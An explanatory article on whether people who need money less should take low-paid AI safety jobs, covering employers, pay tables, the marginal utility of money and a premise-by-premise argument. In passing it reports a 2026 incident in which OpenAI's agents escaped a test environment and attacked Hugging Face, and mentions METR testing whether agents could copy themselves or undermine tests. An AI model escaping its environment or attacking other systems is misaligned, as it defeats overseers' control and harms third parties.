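# Whether people who need money less should take low-paid, high-impact jobs in AI safety

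## AI safety jobs and what they pay

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. It calls for much the same skills as building AI, for which companies pay very large sums. Many people who work in AI safety therefore earn far less than they could elsewhere, and some live on short fellowships. A few can manage on low pay more easily than others because they already have money, live cheaply or support only themselves. Whether these people should be the ones to take the low-paid jobs is the subject of a small debate, mostly among people who think about how to do good with a career.

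### Who does the hiring

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, employ safety staff to work on their own systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a research job on its Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from the company's models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, the researcher would defend models against data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), build tools for interpreting AI reasoning and track how far AI had taken over OpenAI's own engineering and research.

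Outside the companies, nonprofit research groups test models and study ways of controlling them. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, California, which the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes founded in 2022. Its staff measure how long and complex a task an AI agent can finish without help, and whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself or undermine the tests. In 2026 METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR had only about 35 employees at the time, and Barnes attributed this to a lack of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The group accepts computing power from the frontier companies but refuses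 money from them and their staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider visit to METR's office.

Several governments, including the British and American, run institutes that do comparable work. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of central government in London and gets access to several frontier models before their release. Its *Expression of Interest*, from August 2026, called for researchers with ideas, looking more than a year ahead, about how to control AI agents and reconstruct what they did wrong. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, from December 2025, advertised for a research scientist to design evaluations of AI systems and run them in workplaces and other real settings. Only US citizens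 could apply.

Universities employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who work on the same problems, usually on academic pay scales. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, hires research associates on fixed-term contracts at similar pay. Advocacy groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI campaign for laws and treaties to restrict the most powerful systems, and they need organisers, writers and lobbyists more than engineers.

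People can also do safety research on a grant or fellowship, without taking a long-term job. MATS, the largest such programme, pairs each fellow with a mentor for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. LASR Labs in London puts small teams on a project for thirteen weeks, and the Astra Fellowship brings people to Berkeley for five months while they change career. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, lists stipends for these programmes and for the MATS Residency, which pays researchers to follow their own agenda for six to 24 months.

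### What the jobs pay

Companies in this industry pay a base salary in cash plus equity, which is a stake in the company. Equity usually takes the form of options (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (shares that an employee receives after staying for a set time). Nonprofits and governments have no shares to give, so comparing base salaries alone understates the gap between their pay and the companies'.

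OpenAI does not publish its pay, but American employers must state a salary to the federal government when they hire foreign workers on H-1B visas. Dagens used four quarters of those filings, up to December 2025, to report OpenAI's base salary ranges. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Pave (2026), which collects pay data directly from the records of more than 9,000 employers, published the median equity grant to newly hired AI research scientists at two senior grades, P6 (individual researchers) and M6 (managers).

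METR and the government institutes advertise their pay ranges. METR (2026) was hiring "members of technical staff", its general title for researchers and engineers. A later CAISI notice, NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), listed slightly higher pay than the December notice.

| Kind of employer | Post | Pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | OpenAI research scientist | $245,000–685,000 base, plus equity | 2025 | Dagens |
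| Frontier AI company | OpenAI research engineer | $210,000–460,000 base, plus equity | 2025 | Dagens |
| Frontier AI company | OpenAI safety researcher, Preparedness | $295,000–445,000 | May 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| Frontier AI company | OpenAI, average equity per employee | about $1.5 million for the year | 2025 | Fortune |
| Companies of all kinds | Newly hired senior AI research scientist, median equity | $4.09 million (P6), $4.72 million (M6) | August 2026 | Pave |
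| Nonprofit evaluator | METR member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 base, no equity | March 2026 | METR |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute, technical roles | £65,000–145,000, plus pension | August 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| Government | CAISI research scientist | $121,785–197,200 | February 2026 | NIST |
| Public research institute | Alan Turing Institute research associate | £45,505–51,465 | August 2026 | Alan Turing Institute |
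| Public research institute | Alan Turing Institute senior research associate | £57,000–58,482 | August 2026 | Alan Turing Institute |
| Fellowship | MATS | $1,250 a week for 12 weeks | November 2026 | cleverhack |
| Fellowship | LASR Labs | £15,000 for 13 weeks | November 2026 | cleverhack |
| Fellowship | Astra | $8,400 a month for 5 months | November 2026 | cleverhack |
| Funding for independent research | MATS Residency | $155,000–285,000 a year | November 2026 | cleverhack |

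A few enormous equity awards can pull up an average such as OpenAI's, so a typical employee there probably gets less than $1.5 million. Pave's medians do not have this problem, but they cover only senior people, and they count the whole grant at hiring, though an employee normally earns it over several years.

Anthropic has had to disclose more because it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, or over $322,000 for each of about 5,300 employees. Nearly two thirds of the total was stock. The total also includes payroll taxes and benefits, so the average employee received less. However, Anthropic had not yet booked any expense for its restricted stock units by the end of June, because those awards depend on the listing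 going ahead. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the expense still to come from these units at $23.7 billion, an average of roughly $4.5 million per current employee, though the units are surely not divided equally.

Nobody can spend this money straight away. Most of the restricted stock units take four years to earn. After the listing, eligible staff may at first sell or transfer only a tenth of their holdings, and a further 35% after the company publishes its annual results, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The value of the shares is also uncertain. Some investors had expected the company to be worth about $2 trillion, but by October the figure being discussed was $1.5 trillion.

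The value of equity also depends on when an employee joins. Anthropic's outstanding options let their holders buy shares at an average of $2.89, while in April 2026 the company bought shares back at $25.91. People who joined early have made fortunes on the difference. Someone who joins now gets shares at roughly the current price, so the wealth of early employees is a poor guide to what a candidate gives up today by going to a nonprofit.

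### Low pay and forgone pay

People call a job low-paid when it leaves them with little to live on or when they could earn more elsewhere. AI safety has jobs of both kinds.

A MATS fellow receives $15,000 for twelve weeks, a rate of $65,000 a year, but only some fellows get an extension. MATS also provides housing in Berkeley and meals. A research associate at the Alan Turing Institute starts on £45,505, about $61,000, on a fixed-term contract in London, one of the most expensive cities in Europe. Anyone who takes such a post has to consider whether they can cover the rent and support a child on it, and what they will live on when it ends.

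METR's lowest salary for technical staff is $285,548. The group also matches pension contributions up to 8% of salary and serves lunch and dinner. On its *Careers* page, METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", which is fairly accurate. Its minimum is higher than the minimum in OpenAI's filings for either research engineers or research scientists, though OpenAI's top salaries are much higher. METR cannot match the labs' equity. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that people who came over from the AI companies would get similar salaries without the stock.

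Forgone pay is the difference in pay between the best-paid job a person could get and the job they take. As a rough calculation, suppose a senior researcher could have either the top of METR's posted range, $503,116 a year, or a median offer at Pave's P6 grade. The median base salary at that grade is at most about $321,000, the figure for machine learning engineers, who have the highest base pay of the job families Pave compared. A $4.09 million stock grant spread over four years adds about $1.02 million a year. The company job then pays up to $1.34 million a year before tax, assuming the shares hold their value. A researcher who chooses METR forgoes up to $840,000 a year but still earns a salary that almost anyone would call high.

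The gap is even larger for a few people. Pave found that the top 10% of equity packages at the most senior levels of San Francisco Bay Area companies that had raised at least $1 billion started at $45–60 million. Someone with an offer like that gives up more than $10 million a year by working at any nonprofit.

Government pay lies between the fellowships and METR. In December 2025 CAISI offered at most $195,200 for a post in Washington or San Francisco, some $90,000 less than METR's minimum. The UK institute's maximum is £145,000, or about $193,000. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of a 2025 posting, gives the same total for the top grade. The institute has since raised base salary by £5,835 and cut the "technical allowance" by the same amount, so staff gain only through the pension, to which the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary. Meanwhile, METR has moved from a range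 of $250,000–450,000, in an earlier posting for a research stream lead, to its present one. Someone who could work at either place therefore gives up more by choosing government than they did a year ago.

Forgone pay depends as much on what a person could earn elsewhere as on the job itself. A Turing research associate who moves to the AI Security Institute gets a rise even at the institute's lowest listed grade, which pays £65,000. A research engineer who leaves OpenAI for the same institute may lose most of their income. Safety researchers inside the frontier companies forgo little or no pay, so the debate about low pay hardly applies to them. For example, OpenAI advertised its Head of Preparedness job at $555,000 plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

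### The argument in brief

The debate developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Since at least 2018, some of them have argued that low pay deters people who would otherwise do well in important jobs outside the corporate sector, and that people who have no other obligations and don't mind living frugally are a relatively better fit for such jobs. On this view, a tolerance for low pay is a bit like a scarce skill, and people who have it should use it where others cannot. Good candidates who lack it can still ask the employer for more or look for a donor to top up the salary.

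This advice fits some of the jobs above better than others. A single 25-year-old can get through a MATS fellowship without much hardship, but a parent with a mortgage may not be able to, so tolerance for frugal living decides who can take the place. Frugality matters little at METR, where a researcher gives up wealth and the chance to donate much of it, perhaps to fund other people's safety research. The remaining question is whether a person to whom money matters less has a stronger reason than an equally able colleague to take a job that pays far less than they could earn elsewhere, and whether that reason survives once one counts what the forgone money could have done.

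## What it means for money to matter less to someone

The marginal utility of money is how much better off one more dollar makes a particular person. Economists generally assume that it falls as people grow richer, because people pay for food and rent first and spend additional money on things they would miss less. To measure how well off people are, researchers usually look at how happy or satisfied with life they are.

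The simplest guess about how fast marginal utility falls is that utility is the logarithm of annual spending, u(c) = log c. Marginal utility is then 1/c, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for someone who spends $10,000 a year as for someone who spends $100,000. Equal percentage increases in spending add equal utility, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made this assumption in 1738, when he introduced the mathematical idea of utility.

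A more general formula lets the speed vary:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, is the slope of the utility curve. It equals c^(−η), where c is spending and η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility. When spending rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by about η%. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody. If η is 1, utility is logarithmic in spending. If η is 2, a person who doubles their spending gets a quarter as much from the next dollar.

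The ratio of two people's marginal utilities measures how much more a dollar is worth to one than to the other. If one person spends $50,000 a year and another spends eight times as much, $400,000, a dollar is worth eight times as much to the first person at η = 1. At η = 1.26, it is worth 8^1.26 times as much, or about 14 times.

### What happiness surveys show

The figure of 1.26 comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007). The paper combined six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with over 200,000 answers from people aged 30 to 55 about how happy or satisfied they were. It put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and estimated the value of η that best fitted the link between these answers and household income, allowing for age, sex, education, marital status, employment, country and year. The six surveys gave values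 between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37.

That range is narrow compared with estimates of η based on how people gamble or buy insurance, which run from 0 to more than 10. Layard and colleagues also checked whether happy people bunch their answers near the top of the scale, which would make money look less useful to the rich than it is. They found a little bunching, and correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24. But they left out people whose incomes were unusually high or low for their circumstances, so the estimate is weak evidence about a researcher with a million-dollar offer.

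For about a decade, the best-known finding on money and happiness was that people's daily mood stops improving with income above around $75,000 a year. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported it in 2010 from a Gallup survey of Americans. If it held for everyone, a researcher could leave a frontier AI company for CAISI, the US government institute, without feeling worse from day to day.

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) tested this on 33,391 employed American adults. Their phones prompted them at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. The 1.7 million answers rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, with a slope of 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. On these results, the difference in how people feel is the same between household incomes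 of $20,000 and $60,000 as between $60,000 and $180,000, which is what η = 1 predicts. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, and only 1.2% of them, about 400 people, had household incomes above $500,000.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found the plateau again, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose mood improved with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. They suggest that a high income may not relieve heartbreak, bereavement or depression. Among the happiest people, mood rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Neither pattern was visible in the averages, which rose with income in a straight line.

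Money had a small effect on mood at every income level. The correlation between mood and the logarithm of income was 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the differences in mood between people. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. That is roughly 1.2 points for each halving of income, so a fall from $400,000 to $50,000 would lower a typical person's happiness by less than four points. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect as a weekend and less than a third of the effect of a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American and German surveys in which income did not predict daily happiness. Life satisfaction follows income more closely than mood does, with a correlation of 0.17 in Killingsworth's data.

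All these comparisons are between richer and poorer people, whereas someone who takes a low-paid job changes their own income. In their German and British surveys, Layard and colleagues followed the same people over several years. The link between income and satisfaction was about a third weaker for the same person over time than it was between people, though errors in reported income probably explain part of the difference.

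### From averages to one person

An individual's η may differ from the average of 1.26. Layard and colleagues estimated η separately for men and women, for younger and older people, and by education and marital status. The estimates ranged from 1.13 for the least educated to 1.44 for people who had never married, and all were statistically compatible with 1.26. They point out that these estimates don't show how much η differs between individuals within each group.

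Killingsworth did find such differences when he asked participants how important money was to them. He compared people one standard deviation above the average answer with people one standard deviation below it. Mood rose more than four times as steeply with income in the group that cared more about money (a slope of 0.149 against 0.035). Low earners were happier if they thought money unimportant, and high earners were happier if they thought it important.

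The formula can allow for this by giving each person their own multiplier, a, so that u(c) = a log c and marginal utility is a/c. A person's marginal utility can then be low because they spend a lot or because their multiplier is small. If Killingsworth's slopes are used as the multipliers, someone on the sample's median household income of $85,000 who cares little about money gets as much from an extra dollar as someone on about $362,000 who cares a lot. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows why the slopes differ. As Killingsworth says, people who call money unimportant may not care about it, or may have tried to buy a better life and failed.

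The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody can observe and compare two people's satisfaction, so the claim that a dollar does more for one person than for another is a value judgement, not a finding. Layard and colleagues reply, in effect, that people's reports of their happiness behave like measurements of something real. The reports agree with ratings given by friends, and even by strangers who have just met the person. They also correlate with activity in the brain regions linked to good and bad feelings, and they predict who will quit a job or leave a marriage.

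This reply works well for averages over thousands of people, whose quirks in using the scale should roughly cancel out, but it is weaker for two particular candidates. A comparison between them can still hold if the gap in their spending is large. Suppose the person who spends $400,000 gets four times as much out of any given percentage rise in spending as the person who spends $50,000, about the difference Killingsworth found. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is still worth about twice as much to the one who spends $50,000. If the two candidates spent $50,000 and $80,000, the same uncertainty would outweigh the difference in spending.

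### Why money matters less to some people

Wealth is the most durable reason for money to matter less to someone. Jeff Kaufman left a big technology company in mid-2022 for a nonprofit, where he works on an early-warning system for engineered pandemics. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he calculates that if he and his wife paid off their house, they would have about $1 million left. Drawing 4% of that each year and renting out parts of the house would bring in about $100,000 a year before tax, even if neither of them worked. A person in that position keeps this income whichever job they choose.

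A high salary also lowers the marginal utility of money, but only while the person earns it. An engineer on $400,000 may feel that another thousand dollars would make no difference. Once the engineer takes a job at $50,000, a thousand dollars matters as much as it does to anyone else living on $50,000. A high salary therefore does little to make someone suited to low-paid work unless they have saved a good part of it.

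Modest tastes are more likely to last through a change of job, but they depend partly on a person's background. In a comment on *Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger*, a post on the forum LessWrong in praise of earning money, a 24-year-old graduate student wrote that anything above a student's standard of living felt like pure luxury. The student credited training in frugality, but added that class privilege played an immense part, since other graduate students had far less money. Frugal habits can also fade. The commenter lexande, writing on the same group of forums, expects many people in their first well-paid job to want a lower-paid one later, or to burn out, and advises them to save while they can.

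A person's living costs may be low because they have few bills, for example because a partner covers the rent or the mortgage is paid off. This works like extra income. Their costs may also be low because they live where prices are low, but this matters less than it might seem to. If prices halve, someone on the same salary can buy twice as much, so extra purchases matter less to them, but an extra dollar also buys twice as much. Under logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly. At η = 1.26, halving prices makes a dollar worth only about 16% less to them. Someone who moves to Berkeley or London for an AI safety job also loses the benefit of low prices.

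Having no dependants makes money matter much less. A parent who supports four people, including themselves, on one salary has a quarter as much to spend on each. If the parent cares equally about all four, an extra dollar is worth nearly six times (4^1.26) as much as it is to a single person on the same pay. This overstates the gap because a family shares rent and heating, but childcare costs widen it. Kaufman's household spent $3,600 a month on childcare for three children, compared with $964 on food for all five people. Layard and colleagues did not adjust income for household size because they regarded children as a choice. The advantage of having no dependants may also be temporary. People who want children may later have less income per person even if their pay rises, as lexande notes.

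Finally, money can matter less to someone because of what they believe about the future. If they expect money to be useless in ten years, they have less reason to mind losing some of it now, at least the part they would have saved.

### The cost of a large pay cut

Marginal utility measures the value of a small change in income. Many moves into AI safety mean giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each dollar given up makes the next one matter more. The loss from such a move is therefore the full difference in utility, u(before) − u(after). For the engineer who goes from $400,000 to $50,000, multiplying the $350,000 pay cut by the marginal utility of a dollar at $400,000 underestimates this loss. At η = 1.26, the actual loss is more than three times as large.

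The table compares four moves, with the loss from a pay cut from $100,000 to $50,000 set to 1. The calculation treats all pay as spent and leaves out tax.

| Move | Before | After | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling salary to a low-paid job | $100,000 | $50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| High salary to the same low-paid job | $400,000 | $50,000 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The same move, with $100,000 a year from savings and rent | $500,000 | $150,000 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
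| Frontier company to the top of METR's range | $1,340,000 | $503,116 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The high earner loses two and a half to three times as much as the person on $100,000, although an extra dollar mattered far less to the high earner beforehand. So of two people considering the same low-paid job, the one with the lower marginal utility may well give up more by taking it. An outside income of $100,000 cuts the high earner's loss roughly in half. The researcher who joins METR gives up by far the most dollars, but whether this hurts more than the fall from $100,000 to $50,000 depends on η. No survey described above has enough people on such incomes to settle it.

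People don't spend exactly what they earn, which makes a pay cut easier to bear. Kaufman's household income fell from $782,000 in 2021 to $369,000 in 2022 and $154,000 in 2023. He and his wife gave away about half each year, so what they kept, before tax, fell from $382,000 to $80,000, more than two halvings. A household that saved in the good years can spread such a fall over decades, and in this case much of the loss fell on the recipients of the donations, to whom a dollar may be worth far more than to the donor. The formula should therefore use the spending a person can expect over many years, counting their savings. On that basis, a twelve-week fellowship is a very small loss for someone with savings, while someone without any has to live on the stipend.

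The averages may understate the harm to people at the bottom of the income scale. In Killingsworth's analysis, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and mood, and trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38% (the two overlap). For someone without savings, a short contract can reduce that sense of control and make bills harder to pay, even if the weekly pay is adequate.

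### What savings may be worth after powerful AI

People who work on AI safety often expect AI to take over most human work within their lifetimes, and they disagree about what this would do to the value of money. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman describes three futures. In the first, things go very badly and savings are mostly useless. In the second, things go very well and the world is so rich that nobody needs savings. His savings would give his family a better life only in the third, where AI turns out not to matter much, and he thinks this future is less and less likely. He and his wife gave away 81% of their income in 2025, drawing on savings to do it, and he now thinks they should stop paying into their retirement accounts.

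Kaufman had earlier leaned the other way, arguing in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that even people who are very optimistic or very pessimistic about AI should see enough chance of needing money in old age to plan for it. His forecasts for 2028 also don't fit neatly into three futures, since he puts about 10% on disaster, 10% on a very good outcome, and 35% on strange worlds that are neither. Savings might matter most in those strange worlds, though he doubts that moderately higher savings would make much difference there.

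The case for holding on to money is that capital may become the only source of income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that capital and labour depend on each other today. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise, which gives people without capital a share of the gains. Once robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital no longer has this effect. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, whose share has historically been between 20% and 40% in rich countries, and people who entered that period with nothing would have no wages to help them catch up.

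*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models the same worry formally. Its households have the utility function given above and do not know when AI will displace their labour. They save strategically in anticipation, enough to create a gap between the interest rate and the return on capital.

The case for building wealth depends on what a person wants the money for. Trammell advises readers to build up capital as early as possible if they care about how rich they will be relative to others, which he explicitly distinguishes from caring about how much they will be able to buy. Someone with modest tastes cares about the latter. The essay also predicts interest rates many times higher than 5% in a fully automated economy, and at such rates even small savings would grow quickly. That is a reason to have some savings when full automation arrives, but a much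 weaker one to have a fortune.

Scott Alexander makes fun of the scramble for wealth in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks a few oligarchs would end up owning everything only in a narrow range of outcomes between the destruction of humanity and abundance for everyone. Even then, he argues, ordinary people would do fine, since some of the likely oligarchs have promised to give away part of their wealth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged 10%. The argument holds only if the range is as narrow as Alexander says and the oligarchs keep their promises once they no longer depend on anyone else. A person who doubts either has a reason to keep some money.

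If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling however much someone spends, which is another reason not to pursue great wealth. At η = 1.26, going from $50,000 a year to unlimited wealth is worth only about 2.4 times as much as going from $50,000 to $400,000. Logarithmic utility (η = 1) has no ceiling, so this argument depends on a fairly small difference in η at levels of wealth that nobody has surveyed.

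*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a March 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple rule for ordinary savers. They should estimate the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. Someone who puts it at 40% would save 40% of the usual amount. The post recommends saving more than this for people who expect AI to take their own job soon and for people whose employers match their contributions generously.

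A calculation by lexande suggests that even strong beliefs about AI should change a person's spending less than one might expect. Alice has $5 million in savings and future earnings, which she plans to spend at $100,000 a year for 50 years. She has logarithmic utility (in base 10), set to zero at $100 a year, so each year is worth 3 units. She then learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If she sticks to her plan, her expected utility is 82.5. If she spends $550,000 a year for five years and $50,000 a year after that, it falls to 79.4. Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that, which raises her expected utility to 82.9, a gain of about half a percent. The gain is small because people do best when their spending is fairly even, and Alice loses most of what she gains from spending early by being poorer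 if she survives. The calculation is the same if money might stop mattering because of something good instead.

Although Alice's plans change only a little, forgone pay matters 45% less to her than it would if she expected a normal future. Under logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar of lifetime wealth is proportional to the number of years in which she can expect to spend it, and that number falls from 50 to 27.5. Being 1.8 times as rich would have the same effect. This is much smaller than the eightfold difference in the value of a dollar between spending $50,000 and spending $400,000, and if most candidates for a job expect AI to advance quickly, it will do little to distinguish them. The calculation also assumes that Alice's future pay is safe for as long as money matters. If AI takes her job before then, the savings she gave up will be worth more to her.

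## The argument, premise by premise

How much a person would miss the money is only part of their reason for or against a low-paid job. What the job achieves matters too, and so does who would do it otherwise. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Some AI safety posts do a great deal of good.
2. They pay less than the people who could fill them would earn elsewhere.
3. The pay gap keeps good candidates away.
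4. The gap costs some people little.
5. If someone can do a great deal of good at little cost to themselves, it is worth doing.
6. So the people to whom the gap costs little have reason to take these posts.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims about jobs, pay and people, although premise 1 also depends on what one counts as good. Premise 5 is a value judgement. The conclusion follows only if the same job does great good, pays badly and loses good candidates because of its pay, and if the person who can manage on the low pay can also do the work. The evidence for different premises tends to come from different employers, so a reader can accept every premise without having found a job to which they all apply.

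### What each premise requires

Premise 1 as it stands is not enough for a candidate, because an organisation can do great good even if one of its posts adds little, and a post can be vital even if it makes no difference which of two people fills it. The candidate has to ask how much better the work would go with them than with the person who would otherwise be hired.

The evidence for premise 1 mostly shows that people want the work done. According to 金融界, governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help, and Barnes would like a team many times its present size. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, twice its 2026 budget, though he thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. None of this measures how much harm one more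 evaluator prevents, so anyone who accepts premise 1 is relying on judgement.

Premise 2, that the jobs pay less than the alternatives, is the easiest to check. But it has to be checked for each candidate, because how much pay someone gives up depends on what they could earn elsewhere.

Premise 3, that low pay keeps good candidates away, explains why a willing candidate is valuable. If plenty of good people accepted the low pay, the next-best hire would be about as good as anyone, and one more willing candidate would add little. The premise also requires that pay is what puts people off. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, gave some support for this at a House hearing in July 2026, when he said that the government struggles to recruit experts in testing AI because they could easily make more money in the private sector.

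Researchers are leaving lower-paid jobs. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cite a model built on nearly seven million papers, which found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. But companies offer more than money. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay written with Bharat Chandar, describes colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas. According to the essay, people inside the labs use models months before the public can, and AI agents at OpenAI do about three days of work for each day of human labour. A researcher who needs less money may want these advantages as much as anyone.

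METR is a harder case because it cannot find enough people even at its high salaries. One explanation is that few people have the skills. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports the same shortage among the outside organisations that would audit AI companies under a bill in Massachusetts, and says that training more people may take longer than many realise. If skill is the obstacle, being willing to accept low pay helps only among the few who have the skills. The other explanation is that METR's candidates are skilled but have equity offers that METR cannot match. Barnes's remark that talent is the limit is consistent with both explanations.

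Premise 4, that some people lose little from the pay gap, concerns their whole loss in utility, not the value of one more dollar. These people must also be good at the job. Researchers who have already made a lot of money at AI companies are one group that meets both conditions. The loss also depends on how long someone stays. Kratsios wants CAISI to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", and someone with savings loses much less from a year or two on government pay than from a career on it.

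Premise 5 is a modest claim. "Worth doing" means only that the good outweighs what the person gives up, so someone can accept the premise and still think that people may put their own interests first. The premise also leaves open whether taking the post is better than other good things the person might do, such as keeping the company job and donating the difference in pay.

### Three conclusions of different strength

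People who make this argument may have any of three conclusions in mind:

- It is reasonable for the person to take the post.
- The person has more reason to take it than others have.
- The person ought to take it.

A choice is reasonable if it involves no mistake on the person's part. It is easy to show that someone who wants to work on AI safety and can live on the pay can reasonably take the job, just as someone can reasonably leave a law firm to play music. This holds even if premise 3 is false. Refusing the job may be just as reasonable.

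The advice that frugal people without obligations are a relatively better fit for low-paid jobs compares candidates. If two candidates would do the work equally well, the case for taking the post is the same for both, but the case against it is weaker for the one who would lose less. This doesn't show that either has enough reason to take it. If a post did almost no good, a rich candidate would still have more reason to take it than a poor one, but neither should.

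The ranking matters less as the stakes rise, which is a problem for an argument about preventing catastrophes. Suppose a candidate weighs everyone's welfare equally and thinks a good evaluator makes a disaster even slightly less likely. The difference between what two candidates would lose in spending is then trivial compared with the good the job does, so a small difference in ability should decide who takes it. But the loss still affects who will accept. Most people care more about their own lives and families than about strangers, so a candidate who would lose a lot is more likely to say no. A slightly less able candidate who takes the job does more good than a better one who never applies.

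The claim that someone ought to take the job needs further premises. One is that people have a duty to do great good when the sacrifice is small, though philosophers disagree about how far such a duty goes. Another is that the job is better than the person's other options, including taking a well-paid job and donating large sums.

### Why attractive jobs pay less

A compensating wage difference is extra pay for an unattractive job, or pay given up for an attractive one. The idea goes back to Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776), whose tenth chapter lists five things that can make up for low pay or offset high pay: how agreeable a job is, how hard it is to learn, how steady the work is, how much trust it involves and how likely people are to succeed at it. Smith wrote that the public executioner earned more for the amount of work involved than anyone in a common trade, and that hunters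 and fishermen were poor because the work was so enjoyable that more people took it up than could live comfortably by it. He also wrote that "honour makes a great part of the reward of all honourable professions".

AI safety jobs have some of these attractions, and their pay partly fits the list. Smith reckoned that masons and bricklayers earned one and a half to two times as much as common labourers because they had to live through idle weeks. A MATS fellowship is also short-term work, but it carries no such premium. However, a fellow is also learning a trade, and Smith's apprentices worked for nothing while their families often paid for the training.

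The economist Sherwin Rosen turned Smith's idea into a formal model. Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explains a version with two kinds of job, clean and dirty. All workers are equally productive, but they differ in how much they mind dirt. For each worker, Z is the extra spending that would make the dirty job as good to them as the clean one. A worker takes the dirty job if it pays more than Z above the clean job, and otherwise takes the clean one. The pay gap settles where just enough workers accept dirty jobs to fill them.

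The pay gap therefore measures only how much the marginal worker, who is on the point of switching, minds dirt. Someone who hardly notices dirt is paid more than it would take to keep them in the dirty job, and economists call this excess a rent. In AI safety, a nonprofit job is like the clean job, and a company job without the mission is like the dirty one. Some nonprofit staff would stay even if the company paid far more, so the gap is a poor measure of how much they value the work.

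Economists have found it hard to confirm the theory from wage data. In a 1977 study that Williams describes, repetitive jobs paid more, as expected, but jobs that needed physical strength generally paid less. A 1980 review found some clear support and "an uncomfortable number of exceptions". The usual explanation is that studies fail to measure ability. Able people can earn more, and they give up some of that potential pay for better conditions, so good pay and good conditions occur together. Healthcare Economist's *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?* (2012) also says that more capable workers typically have the best conditions. A researcher who leaves a company for a nonprofit is also giving up potential pay for a job they prefer.

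In evidence closer to AI research, Sanders and Schneier report that industry jobs that let researchers publish attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that do not. Many AI safety candidates face a much larger gap. For example, METR's highest salary is more than 60% below what a senior researcher might get from a company, including equity.

Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree about which firms pay the most but disagree about which they would rather work for. Differences in job features other than pay accounted for half of the wage variation that individual workers experienced.

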